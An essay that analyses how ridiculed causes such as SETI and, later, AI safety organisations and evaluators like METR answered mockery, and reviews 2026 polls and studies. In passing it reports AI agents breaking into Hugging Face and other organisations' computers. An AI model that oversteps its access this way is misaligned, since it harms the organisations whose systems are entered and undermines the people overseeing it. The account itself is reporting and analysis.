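Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) use radio telescopes to look for signals from other civilizations. CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little* recounts that in February 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's small SETI program a Golden Fleece, his mock award for wasting public money. In 1981 he persuaded the Senate to cut off the program's funding for the following year.

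Proxmire made arguments as well as jokes. In what appears to be his 1981 speech, reproduced by NAAPO, a group that ran a SETI telescope in Ohio, he argued that the search would cost at least $50.9 million over ten years. He also cited the physicist Frank Tipler, who reasoned that any advanced civilization would have reached our solar system by now, so there probably weren't any. Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress* also complained that NASA had continued the program after Congress refused to fund it.

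The astronomer Carl Sagan then convinced Proxmire in person that the program had scientific merit. According to Stephen Garber's history in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), Proxmire agreed to stop opposing it, and Congress restored the money for 1983. Garber doesn't describe the conversation in detail. In a 1982 petition signed by 70 eminent scientists, Sagan argued that no theoretical argument about aliens could substitute for looking for them, which would have been a good answer to Tipler.

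Sagan was an interested party, since he had helped found the Planetary Society, which paid for its own SETI searches. His success is better evidence for talking to an opponent in private, where the opponent has no audience to entertain and can change his mind without much embarrassment. But a National Academy of Sciences study also endorsed SETI in 1982, so Sagan's visit may not have been the only reason SETI regained its funding.

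The jokes returned when NASA asked for more money in 1990. Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid at the supermarket for 75 cents. Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff said unfair jabs at SETI were an easy way for members to get their names in print. In 1992 the program became the High-Resolution Microwave Survey, a name without any reference to aliens, and NASA moved it to a different division.

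On September 22, 1993, less than a year after the full search began, Senator Richard Bryan proposed a last-minute amendment to end it. The Senate agreed, and Bryan said he hoped this was the end of "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". NASA had been trying for more than a year to meet with him. His office finally called, but at such short notice that nobody from the agency was available.

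Gary Coulter, who managed the program, said that every opponent he had known who listened to its case became at least neutral. But the opponents who agreed to listen were probably the ones most open to changing their minds, and Bryan might have stayed opposed even if he had listened. Coulter's experience is therefore limited evidence that private persuasion works.

Ridicule was only one of the SETI program's problems. Congress was looking for ways to reduce the deficit, and NASA had just fought hard to save its space station. The program received about $12 million a year, less than 0.1% of NASA's budget, so it had no large contractors to lobby for it. Neither biologists nor astronomers fully regarded it as their own. At about the same time, Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge physics experiment that had nothing to do with aliens. But the collider cost billions and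 was badly managed, while even critics seldom accused the SETI program of mismanagement, so the jokes may have made a cheap, well-run program easier to cancel.

The ridicule did lasting damage to SETI's public funding but did not end the research. The nonprofit SETI Institute raised $7.5 million from private donors and continued part of the search, though it had to abandon NASA's survey of the whole sky. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, one of the program's leading scientists says that government agencies later removed rules that had kept SETI researchers from applying for money.

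### What the three cases share

The table treats SETI's recovery and its cancellation as separate episodes, because they ended differently.

| Episode | Scientific endorsement | Visible event | Officials' response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | President's science advisers, 1963 | No single event | Kennedy took an early interest | Ban on most uses of DDT in 1972 |
| Asteroids | Spaceguard report, 1992 | Comet hit Jupiter in 1994 | Brown's committee kept asking for action | Slow growth of the search |
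| SETI, 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | None | Proxmire listened to Sagan | Congress restored funding |
| SETI, 1993 | National Academy of Sciences, 1991 | None | Bryan would not meet NASA | Congress ended funding |

Respected scientists endorsed the cause in every episode, including the failure, so an endorsement may be necessary but isn't enough. A visible event isn't necessary, since two of the three successes happened without one. The clearest difference is that influential officials were willing to listen in the successes, while Bryan was not in the failure. But the budget fight was also harsher in 1993, and four episodes can't show which difference mattered more. The episodes are also subject to selection bias because they are famous.

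Public rebuttal is the hardest part to assess. Carson's case supports it best because millions of people saw her on television, but Kennedy was interested well before that. Early support for the asteroid search came from a committee and its staff, when most of the public had never heard of the problem. For SETI, Sagan explained the search in a cover article for *Parade*, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspapers. The article came out on September 19, 1993, three days before the Senate voted to end the program. Readers hardly had time to write to their senators, so the article's failure doesn't prove much, but it shows that a prominent public explanation can come too late.

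Public explanations may still have helped indirectly. If Carson had not published her evidence, Kennedy's advisers would have had no reason to examine it, and an official who defends a mocked program needs something to cite. The original evidence may therefore be more useful than a reply to any one joke. A group that spends its time answering comedians may neglect the work that would give outsiders a reason to defend it.

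### Groups without strong evidence

A group can rely on outside defenders only if it can persuade careful outsiders. Flat-Earth societies, for example, can't expect help from the National Academy of Sciences. That is good, since an endorsement is convincing partly because the group couldn't have been sure of getting it.

But weak evidence doesn't always mean a group is wrong. SETI researchers could show that their method was sound, but they couldn't show that there was anything to find without finding it. Tarter complained that she had to ask Congress for money on the basis of previous "failures", and critics pointed out that the search had found no aliens, although it had covered only a small part of the sky in its first year. The astronomers who worried about asteroids had an easier task. They could point to craters, count asteroids, and later cite the comet that struck Jupiter.

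Scientific evidence also can't settle a disagreement about values. Even if biologists one day establish that shrimp feel pain, that won't determine how much the pain should matter to someone with a family to feed. Similarly, no panel of experts could have proved that the suffragettes deserved the vote. Outsiders can still help. A farmer or a priest who says that cruelty to shrimp is wrong may surprise people who thought only effective altruists cared. But this is a moral opinion, and listeners who don't share the speaker's values can reasonably reject it.

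Asking for an independent review is also risky. If the Shrimp Welfare Project invited a panel of biologists to judge its work and they concluded that shrimp probably feel nothing, its opponents would quote the report for years, though the charity would also have learned something it needed to know.

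## How AI safety groups were ridiculed and how they answered, to November 2026

Like the astronomers who worried about asteroids, people who worried about AI began by warning of something that had never happened. Apart from those about Roko's basilisk, most early jokes were about how far-fetched the danger sounded. Later, critics focused more on the people giving the warnings and on who paid them.

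### Jokes about a distant danger

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was joking, but he was also arguing that nobody should spend time now on a problem that may arise in the distant future, so AI researchers could rebut him. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. He also argued that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start.

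If Little and Sulik's results on jibes about evolution apply here, the literal answer was probably the more persuasive of the two. But the book came out four years after the joke, and most people who bought it were presumably already curious about AI risk.

The *Terminator* films were the other recurring joke. Newspapers illustrated articles about AI risk with the films' red-eyed metal skeleton, as if researchers feared that robots would come to hate people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, answered with a list of myths and facts. It explained that researchers worried about a very capable system with the wrong goal, which could do harm without a body or malice if it had an internet connection. The explanation was clear, but newspapers kept using the pictures, perhaps because a wrong goal is hard to illustrate with a photograph.

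In March 2023 a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die if AI development continued, and people in the room laughed. Two months later hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous scientists. They weren't responding to the laughter, but a reporter who asked about extinction could now cite them instead of Yudkowsky.

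The heads of the leading AI companies signed too, so critics also suggested that these executives might be calling AI deadly to frighten governments into rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Ng made this accusation in October 2023.

### Ignoring Émile Torres

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once worked on existential risk, began publishing attacks on longtermism in 2021. Longtermism is the view, held by many effective altruists, that protecting the far future should be a top moral priority. Torres called it perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later popularized "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven ideologies, including effective altruism, that they linked to eugenics. The articles made serious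 accusations, but the acronym also works as a caricature because it gives one strange name to people who disagree about many things.

Some effective altruists have since complained that the movement let this criticism spread by ignoring it. Many of them had thought Torres was arguing in bad faith and that a reply would only attract attention. Journalists who looked into the movement then found Torres's articles and little in response.

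The complaint is plausible but overstated. In December 2021 Avital Balwit, an effective altruist, published a long response to Torres on the movement's own forum. Few people who had read Torres in the magazine *Aeon* would have seen it there, so the movement's mistake may have been answering in the wrong place. Torres also had access to large magazines from the start, so silence couldn't have kept the essays obscure. After the Bankman-Fried scandal of 2022, journalists would have looked for critics of effective altruism anyway.

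### A company and a candidate

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement listing the company's agreements with the administration, including a Pentagon contract, and pointing out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller developers.

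Pointing out the exemption was a good factual rebuttal of the claim about startups, but nothing in the statement could prove that Anthropic's warnings were sincere. The statement also didn't win over the administration, though a 2026 dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models probably explains the later hostility better than anything Amodei wrote in 2025.

A company can reply to ridicule in ways that an advocacy group can't. Anthropic has tried to separate itself from effective altruism, which the Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't do. Curi and Caputo quote Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." But eNCA notes that she is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and a leading proponent of effective altruism, so critics can easily make her denial look evasive. Her denial may also suggest that effective altruism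 is something to be embarrassed about.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. In November 2025, when he was running for Congress in Manhattan, a political fund called Leading the Future named him its first target. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Advertisements from an affiliated group attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that had supplied the immigration authorities. The charge was a damaging one among Manhattan Democrats, but it had little to do with AI safety.

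Bores answered that he had left Palantir over that work. He also presented the attacks as a reason to vote for him, telling reporters that he would pass the industry's threats on to his constituents. Having rich enemies in the technology industry can help a candidate in a Democratic primary.

Bores lost the primary to his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026 (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). This doesn't show that his answer failed, because he might have lost by more without it. Its effect is also hard to judge because several other candidates were running and groups that favored AI regulation had spent money on his side. The attacks may have drawn attention to Bores and his cause, and they helped make their sponsors an issue. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) lists the role of big tech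 in elections among the divisive issues on display that night.

### September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X that warned about the dangers of AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by September 25. It also cites a polling firm's estimate that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year.

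Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies to coordinate the speed of development. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for slower development.

The administration's response began on September 14, when Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump also compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push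 for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump, called organizations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

"Hoax" is a claim about AI, so a scientist can dispute it with evidence. "Americanism, not effective altruism" implies that a person has to choose between the two, but it makes no claim that anyone could check. "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests that people warn about AI because it pays. Its targets could publish their financial accounts, but that wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because someone can be paid to warn about a real danger.

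The memo with the line about shrimp followed within days. The press insulted effective altruism too, with the *New York Post* calling it a "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller* calling it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". In the *Fortune* article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) explains why the movement was so easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey of its members, about 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Some members have also argued for open borders.

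Attacks also came from the left and from inside the industry. Gyauch-Lewis's *New Republic* article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". A reply written for Trump's supporters would have answered few of these critics, since one side accused effective altruists of wanting to control the industry and the other accused them of serving it.

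### The case against METR

Amodei's essay made METR a target because it had named METR as a possible inspector. The same day that Trump spoke to Huang, Bass (2026), a commentator on X, set out a chain of financial ties:

1. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures.
2. The stock was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.
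3. Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety field, including organizations that fund METR.
4. METR therefore can't afford to let Anthropic fail.

Bass concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." Even if every figure is right, that doesn't follow, because Anthropic can stop paying an employee who criticizes it but can't cut off a foundation's grants. It is more reasonable to conclude only that METR might hesitate to harm a company whose success enriches its donors.

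METR has said that it takes no money from frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. This rebuts the word "payroll" but doesn't address the point about donors who own stock. Transluce, another evaluator, was more forthcoming, though Bass's post did not single it out. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees' personal holdings supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025, and OpenAI employees' holdings another 6%. A hostile reader could quote those figures as an admission but couldn't expose them as a secret, which is the usual argument for disclosing bad news early.

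Other critics were more careful than Bass. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research center with some of them. Gyges praised METR's candor but wrote that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These criticisms don't depend on METR's work being poor or on anyone in the field being insincere.

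Curi (2026) also reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face affair was married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. The timing was relevant, but someone who distrusted METR could still wonder when the couple first discussed the job.

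The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, combined the accusations in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The article says that "AI companies commission evaluations; safety organizations produce and interpret alarming incidents", that donors then pay journalists to cover the risks, and that the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. It also says that METR's chief executive "has advocated for fringe ideological positions like open borders". The first complaint concerns a possible conflict of interest. The second would be a good case for a technique rebuttal, since a person's views on immigration have no bearing on whether she has tested an AI system properly.

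In November the argument shifted to the rules that evaluators set for themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, over its members' ties to the industry and to effective altruist money. People involved in the Forum sent him its written standard on independence. Five days after his first article, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which mocks the standard with a story about Raggedy Ann and Andy, who start a company called Andythropic. He pointed out that the standard's check on evaluators' employment overlooked recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

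The evaluators' explanation therefore gave a well-informed critic more to criticize, but his complaints had also become specific enough to address. An evaluator can ban its staff from negotiating for jobs at a company they are testing and still carry on its work.

### Who was attacking?

Tyler Johnston tried to find out where the autumn's attacks came from. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Each became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

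Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the AI industry or the White House, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who thought the warnings were industry hype.

Johnston suggests that this was a concerted campaign. The sudden increase is weak evidence for that, because Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay gave everyone something to react to in the same week. People who share views and read the same news will post similar things without planning to. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so his collection can't show what share of the discussion they produced or how many people they persuaded.

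He also has a stake in the dispute, because he runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that criticizes AI companies over their safety promises and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. His article is partly a counterattack. He concedes that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and deserve skepticism, but writes that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets". Even if he is right about the accusers' funding, that doesn't show that METR is independent.

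### The replies

Apart from the spokesperson's remarks, METR appears to have answered mainly by continuing to work. None of the titles on its list of updates, as of November 5, responds to the attacks. The list includes testimony to the Senate about AI agents, a test of OpenAI's monitoring system, and two reviews of Anthropic's latest report on its own risks. It leaves out at least one post, from October, about working with AI companies, so METR may have said more elsewhere.

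In the November review, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. Public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of METR's independence than a statement that it is independent. But few people who had laughed at the "Doomer Industrial Complex" would have read a technical review.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against surveillance, took a different approach on September 14. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, agreed that the technology was dangerous but dismissed as "horseshit" the idea that industry leaders were the best people to write AI policy. "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself," she said. She urged Congress to listen to independent experts instead and to avoid rules that would entrench the largest companies.

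A person who suspects Anthropic of regulatory capture can agree with all of this, so Greer didn't need to convince anyone that Amodei was sincere. Fight for the Future was also in an easy position, because it had spent years attacking technology companies and nobody was accusing it of belonging to effective altruism. Her statement defended the cause but didn't improve the reputation of the groups under attack.

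The blogger Scott Alexander tried to rebut the accusations about motives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers three versions: that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms, or to bring about regulations that favor them. He gives three main reasons for rejecting them all:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Coxon and others had quit AI companies to give warnings, and probably lost millions of dollars by it.
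- Company leaders had the same fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry.
- As corporate plots, these would be very stupid ones.

The first two points are strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. But Alexander goes too far in calling all three stories "clearly false", because Anthropic's leaders could believe their warnings and still prefer laws that suit Anthropic. Sincere warnings about extinction could also distract people from other harms.

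Alexander was less restrained with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who doubts that AI threatens human survival. In September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter because he considered debates a poor way to find the truth, and gave four arguments against AI doom. One was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his case required only that each generation of AI be more capable than the last. He added that Pinker had expressed doubts about further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that AI had kept improving each time.

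This rebuttal was effective because readers could compare Pinker's old predictions with what had happened. But Alexander also called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels were illegal. He imagined reading Pinker's words aloud to him on a stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

Pinker used that taunt as the heading of the first part of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a 52-minute essay he published in *Quillette* seven weeks later. He opened with the most lurid passage from a forecast that Alexander had helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander's letter therefore gave Pinker an occasion for a longer attack, but the exchange also brought Alexander's name and some of his views to the magazine's readers, who might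 never have visited his blog.

Singer wrote the fiercest defense of effective altruism. Besides citing figures on lives saved and attacking cuts in foreign aid, he argued that the movement had been right about AI. It had warned for a decade that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and by then agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers. He also wrote, "I am not an AI doomer," which distanced him from the label but did not dispute that it was an insult.

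Zachary Robinson, by contrast, explained his openness by saying "people are curious to learn about us now". Effective altruism has no leader, so it was unclear who else should speak for it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, an effective altruist charity platform, told the same reporter that the lack of a leader was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

The table shows where the replies appeared and what little is visible of their audiences.

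| Reply | Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for the Future | September 14 | Press release | Written for journalists |
| METR's spokesperson | September 18 | News site Axios | Readers saw the charges in the same article |
| Alexander to Pinker | October 6 | His own blog | 366 likes, 193 comments |
| Alexander on motives | October 15 | His own blog | 261 likes, 230 comments |
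| Singer | October 20 | His own newsletter | 93 likes, 13 comments |
| Robinson | November 9 | News agency AFP | Readers of outlets such as eNCA |

Likes are a poor measure of readership. But even if 100 people read each essay for every person who liked it, Singer would have reached 9,300 people and Alexander's letter to Pinker 36,600. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, though many were probably repeat views.

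The essays on personal sites probably reached mostly people who already followed their authors. One of the first comments under Singer's began, "Exactly. I've been thinking the same thing". Alexander's readers argue with him more, but they had chosen to read a blog that often discusses AI risk. The essays may have helped supporters who needed arguments for their own conversations, but nobody measured this.

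Robinson's interview was more likely to reach bystanders. It also introduced many of them to the mockery, because the article quoted "wacky cult", "The AI Doomsday Cartel" and the shrimp line before it quoted him. He couldn't control that, but those readers at least saw an explanation in the same article as the insults.

### Did the attacks work?

In late September two articles gave opposite impressions of whether the attacks were working. Johnston wrote, "In many ways, this effort is working." Forlini wrote in *Fortune* that since the campaign began, sentiment against AI "seems to have *grown*", and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

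The *Politico* poll can't support that claim. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported the result on September 16, two days after Trump's remarks and the Pentagon's post. The pollsters must have asked most or all of their questions before many people had heard of the remarks or the post, so the 63% is closer to a measure of opinion before the attacks than after them.

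Later polls are more useful. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows that concern was still increasing in a survey from September 18–21, about a week after the attacks began. Among Democrats, 53% said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. On October 8, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

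These figures aren't directly comparable because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone can be "concerned" about a threat that she would not call a "moderate risk". Together, the polls make it unlikely that the attacks had persuaded most Americans that AI was safe. The attacks could still have kept concern lower than it would otherwise have been, particularly among Republicans. The difference between the parties doesn't prove this, since Republicans may already have been less worried before September.

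Johnston meant mainly that politicians and the White House had taken up the critics' arguments, and they plainly had. He and *Fortune* could both be right, because the public could become more afraid of AI while officials became more hostile to the people who warned about it. But the White House's hostility isn't good evidence that the tweets worked either, because Sacks had made a similar accusation eleven months earlier, while he was in the administration.

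None of these polls measured opinion of the groups being mocked. "Shrimp over families" may have made millions of people think less of effective altruists, and a poll about the risks of AI wouldn't detect it. Singer cites *The Economist* for his claim that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles support it. That may be true, but few Americans know those principles, and those who have learned them are probably more sympathetic than average. A single figure also can't show whether approval rose or fell after September.

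The polls are even weaker evidence on whether replying helped. All these results were public by October 8, before Alexander's essay on motives, Singer's article and Robinson's interview, so they can't measure the effect of any of the three. Fight for the Future and METR's spokesperson had replied earlier, but in the same weeks Americans were hearing about Coxon's resignation, rogue AI agents and company leaders who wanted to slow down. Any of those could have raised concern about AI, and each reached far more people than a press release did. Apparently no pollster compared people who had seen a reply with similar people who had seen only the attack.

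### The accord and the midterms

On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" remarks, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). AI safety groups had long wanted outside evaluation, so their cause advanced while the administration ridiculed them.

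This doesn't mean they won the argument. A voluntary pledge fit the White House's preference for letting the industry police itself, and it let officials do something about AI without conceding anything to effective altruists. Companies could also choose evaluators with no connection to the movement. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the companies.

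Anthropic chose METR despite the attacks. On October 15 it announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that it was working with SecureBio, also a nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei had promised this access before the attacks began, so METR's replies to its critics probably had little effect on the decision. It is harder to find out whether other companies avoided METR because of the accusations, since companies seldom announce whom they decided not to hire.

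In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups that favored AI safety had done well. It also said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, supports journalism about AI and was one of the organizations in Bass's chain of accusations, so Transformer isn't a neutral source on the industry's performance.

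Even Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Trump was very unpopular, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Democrats would probably have gained ground even if the Pentagon had never mentioned effective altruism. The campaign groups also chose which candidates to support, so a good record may show that they were skilled at picking likely winners. Few voters can have chosen a member of Congress because of what Singer or Alexander had written two or three weeks earlier.

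## What the findings imply for AI safety organizations

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to warnings about AI, so AI safety organizations don't have to rely entirely on experiments about banks and hamburgers. One set of experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, as critics of these organizations often claim.

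### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The charge depends on a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler version of the distraction claim, that reading about existential risk makes individual people worry less about immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items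 about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't replicate it.

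Hoes is also a useful source for AI safety groups because she plainly isn't one of them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance that she called the worry about extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. A group that cites her should still keep to what she tested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that her results don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Although a reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both extinction and biased hiring software.

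### Who changes their mind

A single reading session can change what ordinary people think about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and their views shifted substantially. Another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, and the wording made little difference. A spokesperson who says an AI "wants" something probably won't change what listeners believe about AI, though some may find it funny.

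*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

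They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
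|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and anyone who found the talk silly could have left without filling in the second survey. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The results suggest that a talk can change the views of curious newcomers, but they are weak evidence about people who would laugh at the title and stay home.

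Experts seem harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. About 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

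Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves. Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to worry less. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the skepticism, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Participants then read one of three warnings or an ordinary news article, and their views barely changed. With 87 people divided among four readings, Field could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, an organization probably can't get respected scientists to defend it by sending them an essay.

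### The missing experiment

None of these studies included ridicule. Nobody appears to have published a trial in 2026 that showed people an attack on an AI safety group, with and without a reply. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a neutral body to test messages about AI and train people to deliver them, modeled on the British organization Climate Outreach. Such a body could also test whether replying to attacks helps AI safety groups.

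In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed Americans quotations about AI, including some from the attackers, without saying who had written them. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies could win, and 21% disagreed, while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Sacks's program was therefore not especially popular, but people who reject it can still laugh at "doomers".

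The closest thing to a trial is a set of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script argued for taking catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead told how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants then stopped dismissing future risks as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

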